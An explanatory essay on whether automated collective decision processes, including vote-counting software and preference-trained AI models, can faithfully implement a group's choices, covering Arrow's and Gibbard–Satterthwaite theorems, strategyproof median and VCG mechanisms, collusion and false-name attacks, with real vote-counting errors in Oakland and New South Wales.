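# Can an automated process faithfully carry out a society's choices when people act strategically?

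## What it means for an automated process to carry out a group's wishes

An automated collective decision process turns many people's reported wishes into one outcome by a fixed procedure, without human judgment. Vote-counting software is the most familiar kind. Others include clearinghouses that assign pupils to schools from families' ranked lists, auction platforms, and AI models trained on many people's preferences. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat a deployed AI system as a function from people's preferences to a collective choice, the same sort of object that voting theorists study.

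Most of the vocabulary comes from two fields. Social choice theory, which began with the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in eighteenth-century France, studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Mechanism design, which is younger and closer to engineering, starts from the outcome a group wants and works back to a procedure that would produce it when participants have their own interests.

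### The rule, and nine voters

A preference profile is the list of everyone's rankings (or valuations) of the options. Take nine voters who must choose among A, B and C:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 1 | C | B | A |

A social choice function, or rule, assigns one outcome to every preference profile. Plurality counts only first choices. Here A and B tie with four each, and if the rule breaks ties alphabetically, A wins. The Borda count gives an option 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and 0 for each third. A gets 8 points, B gets 9 and C gets 10, so C wins. C also beats each rival head to head by 5 to 4, which makes it the Condorcet winner. Instant runoff drops the option with the fewest first places and passes its ballots to their next choice. This eliminates C and elects B by 5 to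 4.

So the same nine honest ballots give three winners under three respectable rules. Similar results also occur without a tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes a case in which 34% of voters put one option first and the other 66% put it last, yet it wins under plurality because the 66% split their first choices among the other options. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a set of 23 ballots on which three well-known methods produce complete rankings, each with a different option on top.

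A process is faithful if it produces the outcome that the agreed rule prescribes for people's true preferences. This is a narrower standard than doing what the group wants. If the nine voters have agreed on plurality, a process that returns A is faithful, even though five of the nine prefer B to A and five prefer C to A. Faithfulness does not settle whether plurality was a sensible rule to agree on.

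The rule is also different from the program that computes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists define a rule as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and different programs can compute the same mapping. They also define it for a fixed set of people and options, so majority rule among two people is, strictly, a different mapping from majority rule among three. A society whose membership changes therefore needs a family of rules, and somebody has to decide how those rules relate to one another.

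A process can fail to carry out a group's wishes in three ways. The group's preferences may give no single answer, people may misreport what they want, or the process may not follow its own rule. These failures have different causes, and fixing one usually does not help with the others.

### Preferences that give no single answer

Condorcet found the standard example in 1785. Three voters rank three options as follows:

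- Voter 1: A over B over C
- Voter 2: B over C over A
- Voter 3: C over A over B

Suppose voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever option a process returns, two of the three voters would prefer a particular other one. If a program must still return an option, and does so by comparing two options and then the winner with the third, the outcome depends on the order of the comparisons, which the voters did not choose. Starting with A against B leads to C, starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with A against C leads to B.

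How often majority cycles occur depends on people's preferences. If every possible profile were equally likely, cycles would become more common as voters and options multiply, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work showing that even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. One kind of agreement that rules out cycles is single-peaked preferences, where the options fit on a line, such as tax rates from low to high, and each person likes options less the further they lie from that person's favourite. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, there is no majority cycle and the median voter's favourite beats every other option. The nine voters above have single-peaked preferences when the options are ordered A, C, B, and the median voter's favourite is C.

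Kenneth Arrow, an American economist, asked whether some cleverer method could avoid the trouble in general. In modern form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets it out, his theorem concerns procedures that turn a preference profile into a group ranking, and it puts five conditions on them:

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure accepts every possible preference profile.
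- Social ordering: it always returns a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two against each other.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.

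Arrow proved that with more than two options, no procedure satisfies all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting meets every condition except social ordering, because it can produce cycles. The Borda count always gives a ranking but violates independence. In the example with nine voters, suppose the four who rank B over C over A change their minds about A and now honestly rank B over A over C. Nobody has changed their mind about B against C, but the scores become A 12, B 9 and C 6, which moves B from below C to above it.

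The theorem shows that no procedure can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting all five conditions. Good decisions are still possible in particular cases, and the theorem matters less where one of the conditions is inappropriate, for instance where everyone knows that preferences are single-peaked. Choosing a single winner instead of a full ranking doesn't help much, since Conitzer and colleagues note that a similar theorem covers rules of that kind. If the procedure can also compare how much different people gain or lose, analogues of Arrow's conditions become compatible, but Arrow thought such comparisons had no meaning.

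People disagree about how much the theorem matters. The political scientist William Riker took it to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Others reply that nobody should have demanded all five conditions, and independence does look like the hardest to justify. In an election with three serious candidates, how voters rank the third is relevant to the choice between the other two. The second reading is more useful to someone building an automated process, because a person has to choose which condition to drop, and that choice can determine who wins.

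Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), starts from "known individual tastes" and asks only whether a satisfactory way of combining them exists. The difficulty he finds would remain even if everyone were truthful and a machine could read their minds without error.

### Reports that differ from preferences

An automated process has to work from the messages people send it. A mechanism consists of the messages people may send and a rule that assigns an outcome to each combination of them. Marginal Revolution's *Leonid Hurwicz, Nobel Laureate* (2007) quotes the Nobel committee comparing a mechanism to a machine that processes messages whether the information in them is true or false. The messages need not be statements about preferences. Hurwicz's *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007) describes a scheme for deciding on public goods in which, in the simplest version,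 each participant submits any number within certain limits.

In *Mechanism Design*, the economist Eric Maskin (2007) gives an example of why simply asking people what they want can fail. An energy authority must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Alice cares about convenience and Bob about safety, and their rankings of the fuels depend on whether they give more weight to the present (state 1) or to the future (state 2).

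| Rank | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gas | nuclear | nuclear | oil |
| 2 | oil | oil | gas | gas |
| 3 | coal | coal | coal | coal |
| 4 | nuclear | gas | oil | nuclear |

The authority wants each of them to get a first or second choice, so its rule prescribes oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Alice and Bob know which state holds, but the authority does not. Suppose it asks them, follows their answer if they agree, and flips a coin between oil and gas if they disagree. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she does best to answer "state 2" whatever the truth is and whatever Bob says. Economists call this a dominant strategy, meaning an action at least as good as any other, whatever the others do. Bob prefers oil to gas in both states, so he always answers "state 1". The authority therefore flips its coin every time and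 picks the right fuel half the time.

A mechanism is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. The coin-flip mechanism plainly is not, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem establishes that strategyproofness is out of reach for a very wide class of voting rules. But a mechanism can fail to elicit the truth and still deliver the right outcome. Maskin's authority can instead let Alice pick a row and Bob a column of this table:

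| | Bob picks Left | Bob picks Right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice picks Top | oil | coal |
| Alice picks Bottom | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Left is a dominant strategy for Bob because he prefers oil to coal and nuclear power to gas. Alice expects him to choose Left, so she picks Top, because she prefers oil to nuclear power. The outcome is oil, as the rule prescribes. In state 2, Bottom is dominant for Alice, Bob's best reply is Right, and the outcome is gas. Both pairs of choices are Nash equilibria, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own action. Implementing a rule means designing a mechanism whose equilibrium outcomes are the ones the rule prescribes. This table implements the authority's rule without anyone reporting a preference.

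In state 1, Alice's best choice depends on Bob's, because she would do better with Bottom if he picked Right. The solution therefore requires Alice to know Bob's preferences and trust him to act on them. This is easy enough to assume for two people and four fuels, but much harder to assume for a city.

### Processes that depart from their own rule

An equilibrium also needs something to carry it out. Hurwicz objected to the common claim that Nash equilibria enforce themselves, because it assumes that people will make only legal moves and that some machinery will produce the outcome the rules specify. Insincerely ranking a dangerous rival last is a legal move in most elections, while altering the stored ballots is illegal. A mistake in the machinery can do as much damage as either.

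Wrongly configured election software can fail to carry out voters' choices. In November 2022, the registrar of Alameda County, California, used a misconfigured system to count ranked ballots. The system should have moved a ballot straight on to its next ranking when the voter had selected nobody for a given round (Ballotpedia, 2023). Officials declared Nick Resnick the winner of an Oakland school board seat, but KTVU's *Election error in Alameda County names new winner in District 4 race* reported that the corrected count moved Mike Hutchinson from third place to first. Two organisations that support ranked-choice voting had found the error while auditing the results.

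Conway, Blom and colleagues (2016), in *An analysis of New South Wales electronic vote counting*, recounted the Australian state's 2012 local elections and found an error in the official software. The counting method has a random element, so they measured how the error changed a candidate's chance of winning. Rina Mercuri, who narrowly missed a council seat in Griffith, would have had a 91% chance without the error, which cut it to about 10%. The electoral commission corrected its code. The same researchers then looked at the 2016 elections and found two new errors.

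Outsiders caught these mistakes because they had access to the election data, but they do not always have access to the program. Alaska's ranked-choice software is proprietary. *Counting by the Book* (2026) therefore builds its own version of the state's statutory count, verifies it in the proof-checking language Lean, and compares its results with the published round-by-round totals. Outsiders can do little more than this. Agreement on past elections is good evidence of how the official software behaves, but it cannot prove what that software would do with a new pattern of ballots.

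### What automation changes

Automation fixes the rule in advance and applies it identically to every case. This partly helps with the third kind of failure, because anyone with the ballots and a precise statement of the rule can repeat the count, which is how the errors in Oakland and Griffith were found. It also helps people who want to exploit the rule, because they have time to study it and a trick that works once will work again wherever the same conditions recur.

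Scale can be a weakness as well as a strength of automation, because one mistake can affect many elections. In Alameda County, a single wrong setting put ranked-choice contests in several jurisdictions at risk, though the registrar found that it had changed only one result.

The loss of discretion is harder to assess. Hurwicz noted that some rules can be enforced without people, such as by devices in parking lots that slash the tyres of drivers who leave by an unauthorised exit. But he put more weight on "intervenors", people who sympathise with the rules and have the standing to stop others from abusing them. A committee chair who suspects that a faction is voting insincerely can reopen the discussion, although the chair may belong to that faction. A counting program cannot do so unless its designers provide for it, and an insincere ballot looks just like a sincere one.

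With AI models, there may be no agreed rule to check against. Conitzer and colleagues point out that training a model on the judgments of diverse people already combines their preferences, implicitly and not very transparently. Someone has to specify what such a model should be faithful to before anyone can call it faithful.

Automation does not fix the first two failures. Three voters in a Condorcet cycle have no majority winner no matter how fast a computer counts their votes, and Alice has the same reason to answer "state 2" whether a clerk or a computer flips the coin.

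## Proofs that no general rule is safe from strategic reports

Under plurality, the nine voters' honest ballots leave A and B tied, and the alphabetical tie-break elects A. The ninth voter ranks C over B over A, so this is their worst possible result. They can't make C win, but if they falsely rank B first, their second choice wins by 5 to 4.

The process is no longer faithful to plurality, but the group may not have lost anything. Five of the nine prefer B to A, so the lie produced the result a majority preferred.

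With these nine preferences, replacing plurality with the Borda count or instant runoff would prevent any single voter from gaining by lying, but with other preferences a voter can gain by lying under the Borda count. When critics pointed out such tricks, Borda replied, "My rule is intended for honest men!" *Strategic Manipulation in Elections* (Singh and de Raaij, 2026) gives an example with three voters and four options. Two voters rank B, A, C, D and the third ranks A, B, C, D. Honest ballots give B 8 points, A 7, C 3 and D 0. If the third voter reports A, C, D, B instead, B falls to 6 and A wins with 7. This time, the lie defeats the first choice of two of the three voters.

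The philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson wrote in 1961 that a voting procedure safe from strategic voting seemed unlikely to exist, but they proved something similar only for a limited class of procedures (Vlek 2009, *Allan Gibbard*). The American philosopher Allan Gibbard proved the conjecture for every significant voting system that does not use chance in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973). The economist Mark Satterthwaite had independently proved the same result in a doctoral thesis. According to WhyDoMath's *From Impossibility to Possibilities*, Satterthwaite could not publish that version because a journal had already accepted Gibbard's. Satterthwaite instead connected the result to Arrow's theorem in *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions* (1974), which a journal published in 1975.

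### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The theorem applies to rules that pick exactly one winner for every possible profile of rankings, without using chance. When at least three options can win, each for some profile, such a rule is strategyproof only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one particular voter always gets their favourite among the options that can win.

The number three refers only to options that can win, even if the ballot lists more. With two possible winners, majority voting is strategyproof, because a voter can lie only by voting for the option they like less. A rule that always returns the same option is strategyproof too, because no ballot affects the result. A dictatorship is also strategyproof, because the dictator has no reason to lie and nobody else's ballot counts.

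The assumption most open to challenge is that the rule must handle every possible profile, since some groups have preferences with a known structure, such as single-peaked ones. Using a more sophisticated program does not help, because the theorem concerns the mapping from ballots to winners, however it is computed. It covers a neural network that picks one of three options as well as a show of hands.

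### Why the theorem holds

The shortest proof of the theorem uses a property called monotonicity. A rule is monotonic if a winning option X still wins after some voters change their rankings, as long as nobody moves any option from below X to above X.

Every strategyproof rule is monotonic. Endriss (2019), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, proves this by supposing that a rule is not monotonic. Then some change of the permitted kind makes X lose. Make the change one voter at a time and stop at the first voter whose new ballot replaces X with another winner, Y. There are two cases:

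- The new ballot ranks X above Y. A voter who truly holds the new ranking would get Y by being honest and X by submitting the old ballot, so lying pays.
- The new ballot ranks Y above X. The old one must do so too, because Y was not allowed to overtake X. A voter who truly holds the old ranking would get X by being honest and Y by submitting the new ballot, so again lying pays.

Muller and Satterthwaite (1977) proved in *The Equivalence of Strong Positive Association and Strategy-Proofness* that the two properties are equivalent in this setting. The Muller–Satterthwaite theorem, that a monotonic rule with three or more possible winners has a dictator, completes the argument.

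Two voters and three options are enough to show why. First, if a rule is monotonic and every option can win under it, it never picks an option that everyone ranks below some other option. Suppose everyone prefers X to Y but Y wins. If every voter moves X to the top, no option overtakes Y, because X was already above it, so by monotonicity Y still wins. But X wins for some set of ballots, and by monotonicity it still wins if every voter moves it to the top, however they order the other options. So X wins whenever everyone ranks it first, which contradicts Y's win.

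Now consider two voters who rank A, B, C and B, A, C. C cannot win, because both prefer A to it. Suppose A wins. (If B wins, the same argument works with the voters' roles exchanged.)

| Step | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | B, A, C | A | By assumption |
| 2 | A, B, C | B, C, A | A | Both prefer B to C, so C loses. If B won here, monotonicity would make it win in step 1. |
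| 3 | C, A, B | B, C, A | C | Both prefer C to A, so A loses. If B won here, it would still win after voter 1 moved A to the top, but step 2 rules that out. |
| 4 | C, B, A | B, C, A | C | Nothing has overtaken C since step 3. |
| 5 | C, B, A | B, A, C | C | Both prefer B to A, so A loses. If B won here, it would win in step 4. |

In step 2, A wins although voter 2 ranks it last. Voter 2 cannot rank A any lower, so by monotonicity A wins whenever voter 1 ranks it first. Step 5 shows the same for C, and repeating steps 3 to 5 with B and C exchanged shows it for B, so voter 1 is a dictator.

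Demuynck (2026), in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, extends a two-voter result to any number of voters by following a 2001 proof by the economist Arunava Sen. Two of the voters are made to always submit the same ballot, which leaves a strategyproof rule with one fewer voter. If such rules always have a dictator in smaller groups, this one does too. If the dictator is outside the pair, that person also dictates under the original rule. If the pair dictates, the two-voter result implies that one of them does, and strategyproofness ensures that it is the same one whatever the others report.

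Gibbard's own proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem used Arrow's theorem. Reny later found a single argument that proves both (*Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, 2001), and Nipkow derived Gibbard–Satterthwaite from Arrow's theorem in a form that a computer can check (*Social Choice Theory in HOL*, 2009). Nobody disputes the theorem, but people disagree about how closely its assumptions match real decisions.

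### Messages that are not ballots

Gibbard proved a broader result that covers any mechanism (Gibbard's term is "game form"), whether people rank options, award marks, make bids or abstain. If a mechanism without chance has at least three possible outcomes, and everyone has a dominant strategy whatever their preferences, then one participant can secure any of the outcomes regardless of what the others do.

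Suppose everyone always has a dominant strategy. Then people could report their rankings to a computer, which would act for them using a list of each person's best action under each possible ranking. Nobody could gain by lying, because a true report already leads the computer to take their best action. The computer and the mechanism together therefore form a strategyproof voting rule, so one of the participants is a dictator.

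Maskin's table for the energy authority fits the theorem. It has four possible outcomes and neither consumer can dictate the outcome, so for some preferences one consumer must lack a dominant strategy, as Alice does in state 1.

Approval voting, where people approve as many options as they like and the most approvals win, is not safe from strategic voting either. Suppose ties are broken alphabetically, four of the nine voters approve only A, four approve only B, and the ninth prefers C to B and B to A. The ninth voter should approve both C and B, which elects B, because approving C alone leaves a tie that A wins. Now suppose the supporters of A approve C as well, so that all three options have four approvals before the ninth voter acts. Approving C alone now elects C, while approving both C and B creates a tie that B wins. Both ballots are consistent with the ninth voter's ranking, but which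 one is better depends on how the others vote.

The broader theorem also applies to processes that infer preferences from behaviour. For example, a city's software might choose one of three bus networks from residents' travel records. Residents who know this can take buses they don't need in order to influence the choice. Their trips then serve as messages to a mechanism with three possible outcomes. Unless the software uses chance or lets one resident decide the outcome, a resident could have preferences for which no pattern of travel is best regardless of what everyone else does.

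A lie is harder to define in this case. Vlek explains that a game form does not specify which action is honest, so manipulation can be defined only after someone specifies which actions honestly express each set of preferences. For bus passengers, the obvious choice is to travel as they would if nobody were counting. Under that definition, residents' preferences determine how they travel, and their travel determines the network, so the whole process is a voting rule. If it has no dictator and all three networks remain possible, some resident would gain in some situation by travelling differently.

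The theorem assumes that people care only about the outcome. But a bus trip takes time and money, so many residents would not bother to distort their travel for a slightly better network. Ordinary ballots lack this practical protection, because falsely ranking B above C takes no extra time or money. The protection is weaker when false behaviour takes little effort, as with clicks on a website, and it gives the advantage to people with time to spare.

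The theorem still applies to a mechanism that tries to catch strategists by keeping years of data on each person and ignoring behaviour that looks out of character. A strategy can be a plan for years of behaviour, so a patient strategist can act consistently from the start. The filter may also throw out the votes of people who have honestly changed their minds.

### Rules that use chance

Lotteries offer a way to get honest reports. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, considers rules that turn rankings into a probability for each option. Such a rule is strategyproof if no voter can raise their expected utility by misreporting, however strongly they prefer one option to another.

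The simplest of Gibbard's examples is random dictatorship: put all the ballots in a hat, draw one and elect its first choice. If yours is drawn you want your favourite on top, and if it is not drawn its contents do not matter. Another example draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them, using ballots already collected. Lying can only swing the vote towards whichever of the two you like less. A third tosses a coin to decide which of these methods to use. For the nine voters they give these probabilities:

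| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 |
| Majority vote on a random pair | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Coin toss between the two methods | 2/9 | 7/18 | 7/18 |

Random dictatorship gives C a one-in-nine chance of winning, although C beats both rivals head to head and no voter ranks it last. Otherwise, the winner is an option that at least four of the nine voters rank last.

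The random pair looks much better here, but only because there are three options. An option that beats all the others wins whenever the draw includes it, which happens with probability 2/m when there are m options. With ten options, that is one chance in five. The method can also pick an option when every voter prefers a different one. If all nine voters ranked A first, B second and C third, it would still elect B one time in three.

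Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either lets only one voter's ballot affect the result or lets only two fixed options win. If there are at least three options and the rule never gives probability to an option that everyone ranks below another, it must be a lottery over dictators. If it also treats all voters alike, it must be random dictatorship, with each voter equally likely to be the dictator. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard 1978) extended the analysis from rankings to other kinds of message.

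Random dictatorship can also be worse for everyone than a certain compromise. If each supporter of A or B values C at more than halfway between their best and worst options, all nine would rather have C for certain. For an A supporter who values A at 1, C at 0.9 and B at 0, the lottery is worth about 0.54 and C is worth 0.9. Gibbard showed that with three or more options, only an outright dictatorship is both strategyproof and never produces a lottery that everyone would exchange for another. He judged lotteries over his two simple kinds of rule "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions". That seems right for choosing a government but too harsh for small repeated decisions, such as who picks the film each week, where the luck evens out.

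### Rules that return several winners or a whole ranking

A limit also applies to rules that allow ties, as most voting rules do. Whether a voter can gain by lying then depends on how voters compare sets of winners. Endriss describes optimists, who judge a set by the member they like best, and pessimists, who judge it by the member they like least. John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz proved in 2000 that if there are at least three options, each of them can be the sole winner, and neither optimists nor pessimists can ever gain by lying, then there is a voter whose favourite is always among the winners.

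That is a weaker power than dictatorship. But if the rule treats voters alike, all of them must have it, so every option that anyone ranks first must be among the winners. One rule that meets the conditions returns everyone's first choices. For the nine voters it returns A, B and C, so they still have to choose among the same three options. If they then draw lots, the whole procedure is a rule that uses chance, and Gibbard's 1977 theorem applies.

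Another possible way out is to return a full ranking, which gives voters more to care about than who comes first. Lederer (2026) shows in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* that this mostly fails too. Lederer measures the distance between two rankings by counting the pairs of options they order differently (the Kemeny distance), and assumes that voters want the group's ranking to be as close as possible to their own. A method is then strategyproof if nobody can bring the group's ranking closer to their true ranking by reporting a false one.

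Lederer's main theorem rules out any strategyproof method that satisfies two mild conditions. Anonymity means that it does not matter who submits which ballot, and unanimity means that if every voter ranks X above Y, so does the group. The impossibility holds in the following cases:

- There are at least five options and an even number of voters.
- There are exactly four options and the number of voters is a multiple of four.

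These limits are partly real, since Lederer found that some methods do meet all the conditions when there are four options and three or five voters. But with five or more options and an odd number of voters, at least three, no method meets them if the group's ranking must put X above Y whenever all voters but one do. In a large electorate, that requirement is barely stronger than unanimity.

A computer did much of the proof. For five options and two voters, Lederer wrote the conditions as a logical formula with 227,880 variables and more than 59 million clauses, and a program showed in under a minute that the formula has no solution. The same method worked for four voters and four options, and ordinary mathematical arguments extended both results to larger numbers. A readable version of the two-voter case takes more than 20 pages, so Lederer also verified the full theorem with the proof-checking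 program Isabelle.

Lederer proved that with at least four options and nine voters, no strategyproof method always returns the majority's ranking when the majority preferences form one. This result doesn't apply to the nine-voter example, which has only three options. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking with the smallest total distance from all the ballots, which in the example is C over B over A. With three options and a suitable tie-break, the rule is strategyproof in Lederer's sense.

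Even with three options, the protection depends on voters caring about the whole ranking. If the group uses the ranking only to appoint whoever comes first, the Kemeny rule is then a rule for choosing one winner, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again.

### What the theorems leave open

All these results prove that, for some combination of preferences, someone can gain by lying. They don't estimate how often such combinations occur, and they don't cover groups that lie together, which can do more than individuals. Under instant runoff, none of the nine voters can gain by lying alone, but if two supporters of A rank C first, the count eliminates A and then elects C, which both prefer to B.

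A voter also has to know which false ballot will help. The ninth voter can safely switch to B under plurality only by knowing that the others have split evenly between A and B. If they had split evenly between A and C, the same false ballot would have elected A instead of C. Endriss notes that the usual assumption of full knowledge is fairly realistic for a small committee, and that groups of voters may learn enough from polls even in a large election. That worst-case assumption is sensible for designing a defence against manipulation, but it is a poor way to predict what voters will do. Vlek lists ignorance, integrity and stupidity as reasons people might not manipulate, then quotes a reply that the ignorance and stupidity in question are a normal part of human life.

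Lederer measures how much a voter can gain by lying when a method returns a ranking. The measure is the largest factor by which a lie can increase the number of pairs of options on which the group's ranking agrees with the voter's true one. For the Borda count and similar scoring methods, this factor has no limit, because a voter who agrees with the result on no pair can sometimes gain by lying. For the Kemeny rule with five options, it lies between 5 and 10. A method that orders options by the worst rank any voter gives them reduces it to 3. In a large electorate, however, every option will probably have at least one voter who ranks it last, and the tie-break then determines the whole ranking.

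Lies can also backfire. Under the Borda count, honest ballots from the nine voters elect C by one point over B. A supporter of B might move C to the bottom of the ballot to close the gap. All three options would then have 9 points, and the alphabetical tie-break would elect A, which that voter likes least. If all four supporters of B did the same, A would win outright with 12 points.

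## Proofs of when honesty can be the best choice, for participants and for the operator

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem may not apply when a group's preferences have a known structure, and a rule can then be strategyproof without a dictator or lotteries. Theorists have mostly assumed either that the options lie on a line or that people can value outcomes in money. Under either assumption, participants can have a reason to be honest, but the operator who collects their reports also needs a reason to be honest.

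### Options on a line

When preferences are single-peaked, people prefer the nearer of any two options on the same side of their favourite. They can rank options on opposite sides either way, so someone whose favourite room temperature is 20 degrees may like 23 better than 19.

Three people share an office and want it at 18, 20 and 25 degrees. If the thermostat uses the mean of the temperatures they report, honest answers give 21. If the others are honest, the person who wants 25 can get it by reporting 37, and the person who wants 18 can get it by reporting 9.

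If the thermostat uses the median, honest reports of 18, 20 and 25 set it to 20. The person who wants 25 can't raise it, because any report above 20 leaves 20 in the middle. Reporting less than 20 would lower the temperature, so a report of 19 would set it to 19. Similarly, the person who wants 18 can only raise the temperature by misreporting, and the person who wants 20 already has it. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits Duncan Black with showing that the median rule is strategyproof.

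With the options in the order A, C, B, the median rule elects C for the nine voters, and none of them can gain by lying. But suppose one supporter of A actually ranks A first, B second and C last. If this voter is honest, C still wins, which is the result they like least. If they name B instead, there are three ballots for A, one for C and five for B, so the median moves to B. The median rule's protection against lying therefore depends on the assumption about preferences, which an operator who collects only favourites cannot check.

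The French economist Hervé Moulin worked out which other rules are safe. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considered rules that ask people only for their favourite, treat everyone alike and never choose an option that everyone would swap for another. Every strategyproof rule of this kind is a median of the real ballots and some fixed ballots that the designer adds in advance. There must be fewer fixed ballots, or "phantom votes", than people. With three people the designer can add two:

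| Phantom votes | All five ballots in order | Result | What the rule amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at each end of the scale | coldest, 18, 20, 25, hottest | 20 | The ordinary median |
| Both at the cold end | coldest, coldest, 18, 20, 25 | 18 | The lowest report wins |
| Both at 21 | 18, 20, 21, 21, 25 | 21 | Stay at 21 unless everyone wants to move the same way |

Strategyproofness therefore leaves the designer a lot of freedom. Consider a committee that divides a budget between parks and roads. One member wants nothing for parks and two want everything for parks. The ordinary median gives parks the whole budget. Adding phantom votes at one third and two thirds gives parks two thirds of the budget, which matches the share of members who favour them. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, prove that evenly spaced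 phantoms give the only strategyproof rule that is proportional in this way. Both rules are strategyproof, so whether a majority should take everything or only its share is a political choice.

### Several issues at once

Moulin described the extension to two-dimensional choices as difficult and left it as an open problem. The obvious approach, taking a separate median or majority vote on each issue, remains strategyproof if nobody's opinion on one issue depends on the outcome of another. Often, though, opinions do depend on other outcomes. For example, a resident may want a large library only if the town also builds a car park, so their best vote on the library depends on the result for the car park.

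The textbook chapter *Aggregation* notes that voting on issues separately, even when they are independent, is generally not Pareto efficient, meaning that some other outcome may be better for everyone. Suppose there are three residents and three projects, and each project is worth 5 to a different resident and −1 to each of the other two. Every project loses by two votes to one, yet building all three would leave each resident 3 better off. The residents could get all three built by trading votes, but each would then have to vote for a project they oppose.

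This is a serious restriction, since few public decisions have only one dimension. It also applies to proposals to train AI models on the median of people's feedback.

### Paying for influence

Majority votes on the three projects go wrong because a vote does not express how much a project matters. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, asks for that information and uses payments to keep it honest. Each person reports what every outcome is worth to them in money. The mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total, then charges each person for the loss that their participation causes the others:

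*payment = the highest total value the others could have had without this person − the total value the others get from the chosen outcome*

Suppose a proposal costs nothing to carry out and is worth $6 to Dana, $3 to Eli and −$7 to Fay. The total is $2, so it passes.

| Person | Value | Total for the other two | Decision without this person | Payment | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | +6 | −4 | Reject | 4 | +2 |
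| Eli | +3 | −1 | Reject | 1 | +2 |
| Fay | −7 | +9 | Accept | 0 | −7 |

Economists call this version the pivotal mechanism because only people whose report changes the decision pay anything. *A System for Distributed Mechanisms* (2007) places it in a family of mechanisms named after the economist Theodore Groves. These mechanisms differ only in an extra charge or rebate for each person, which depends on the other people's reports.

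Dana's report affects whether the proposal passes but not what she pays if it does. If she claims any value above 4, it passes and she pays 4. She values it at 6, so if she blocked it by claiming less than 4, she would lose the net gain of 2. Fay could block it by claiming a loss of more than 9, but she would then pay 9 to avoid a loss of 7.

The mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value. A person's net result equals their true value for that outcome plus the values the others reported for it, minus an amount that their own report cannot change. An honest report therefore leads the mechanism to choose the outcome that maximises that person's net result, whatever the others report. Participants may not see this, and laboratory experiments have tested whether they do.

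Gibbard's theorem about mechanisms in general still holds, because it allows people to have any preferences over outcomes, which here include payments. VCG, by contrast, assumes that everyone prefers to pay less and that payments do not affect how much anyone values the proposal. It also treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone. If Fay is poor, 7 dollars may be all she can offer to avoid a serious harm.

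### The money that nobody can have

Dana and Eli pay 5 between them, but the proposal is worth only 2 to the group. If the 5 leaves the group, the three members are 3 worse off in total than if they had rejected the proposal. The decision is efficient only if someone counts the money as a benefit.

Returning the 5 in payments to the three people in equal shares would change their incentives. Fay, who pays nothing, would receive about 1.67. If she exaggerates her loss to 8, the proposal still passes, but Dana now pays 5 and Eli pays 2, so Fay's share rises to about 2.33.

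The economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that if people may place any money value on any outcome, no strategyproof mechanism can always choose the outcome with the highest total value and always have payments that add up to zero.

Some of the money can sometimes be refunded, and *A Distributed Platform for Mechanism Design* (2008) mentions a method for doing so. A refund preserves the incentive to report honestly only if the recipient's own report cannot change it. One scheme gives each of three people a third of the smallest sum that the mechanism could have collected, given the other two people's reports. Dana, Eli and Fay would get nothing back under this scheme, because for any two of their reports, some third report would leave nobody paying.

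Giving the money to an outsider preserves the incentives of everyone in the group. But the outsider then profits from close disagreements, so an operator who receives the money has a reason to manufacture them.

### Friends and false names

VCG protects against individuals who lie, but not against pairs who lie together. If Dana and Eli both claim +100, the proposal would still pass if either one were removed, so neither pays. They save 5 dollars, and Fay is no worse off than if they had told the truth.

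The same trick can pass a proposal that does far more harm than good. If Fay's loss were 50, the true total would be −41, yet two claims of +100 would still pass the proposal without anyone paying. Dana does take a risk, because if Eli went back to +3 without telling her, she would pay 47 for something worth 6 to her. But Eli has no reason to do this, since given Dana's claim, the proposal passes and he pays nothing either way. The two exaggerated claims and Fay's honest one form a Nash equilibrium, so although honesty is a dominant strategy here, it is not the only stable way to behave.

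Dana can remove the risk by acting as her own accomplice under a second name. If she claims +10 under each name, the reports are +10, +10, +3 and −7. The proposal would still pass if either one of her reports were removed, so she pays nothing instead of 4. This is a false-name attack, which computer scientists also call a Sybil attack.

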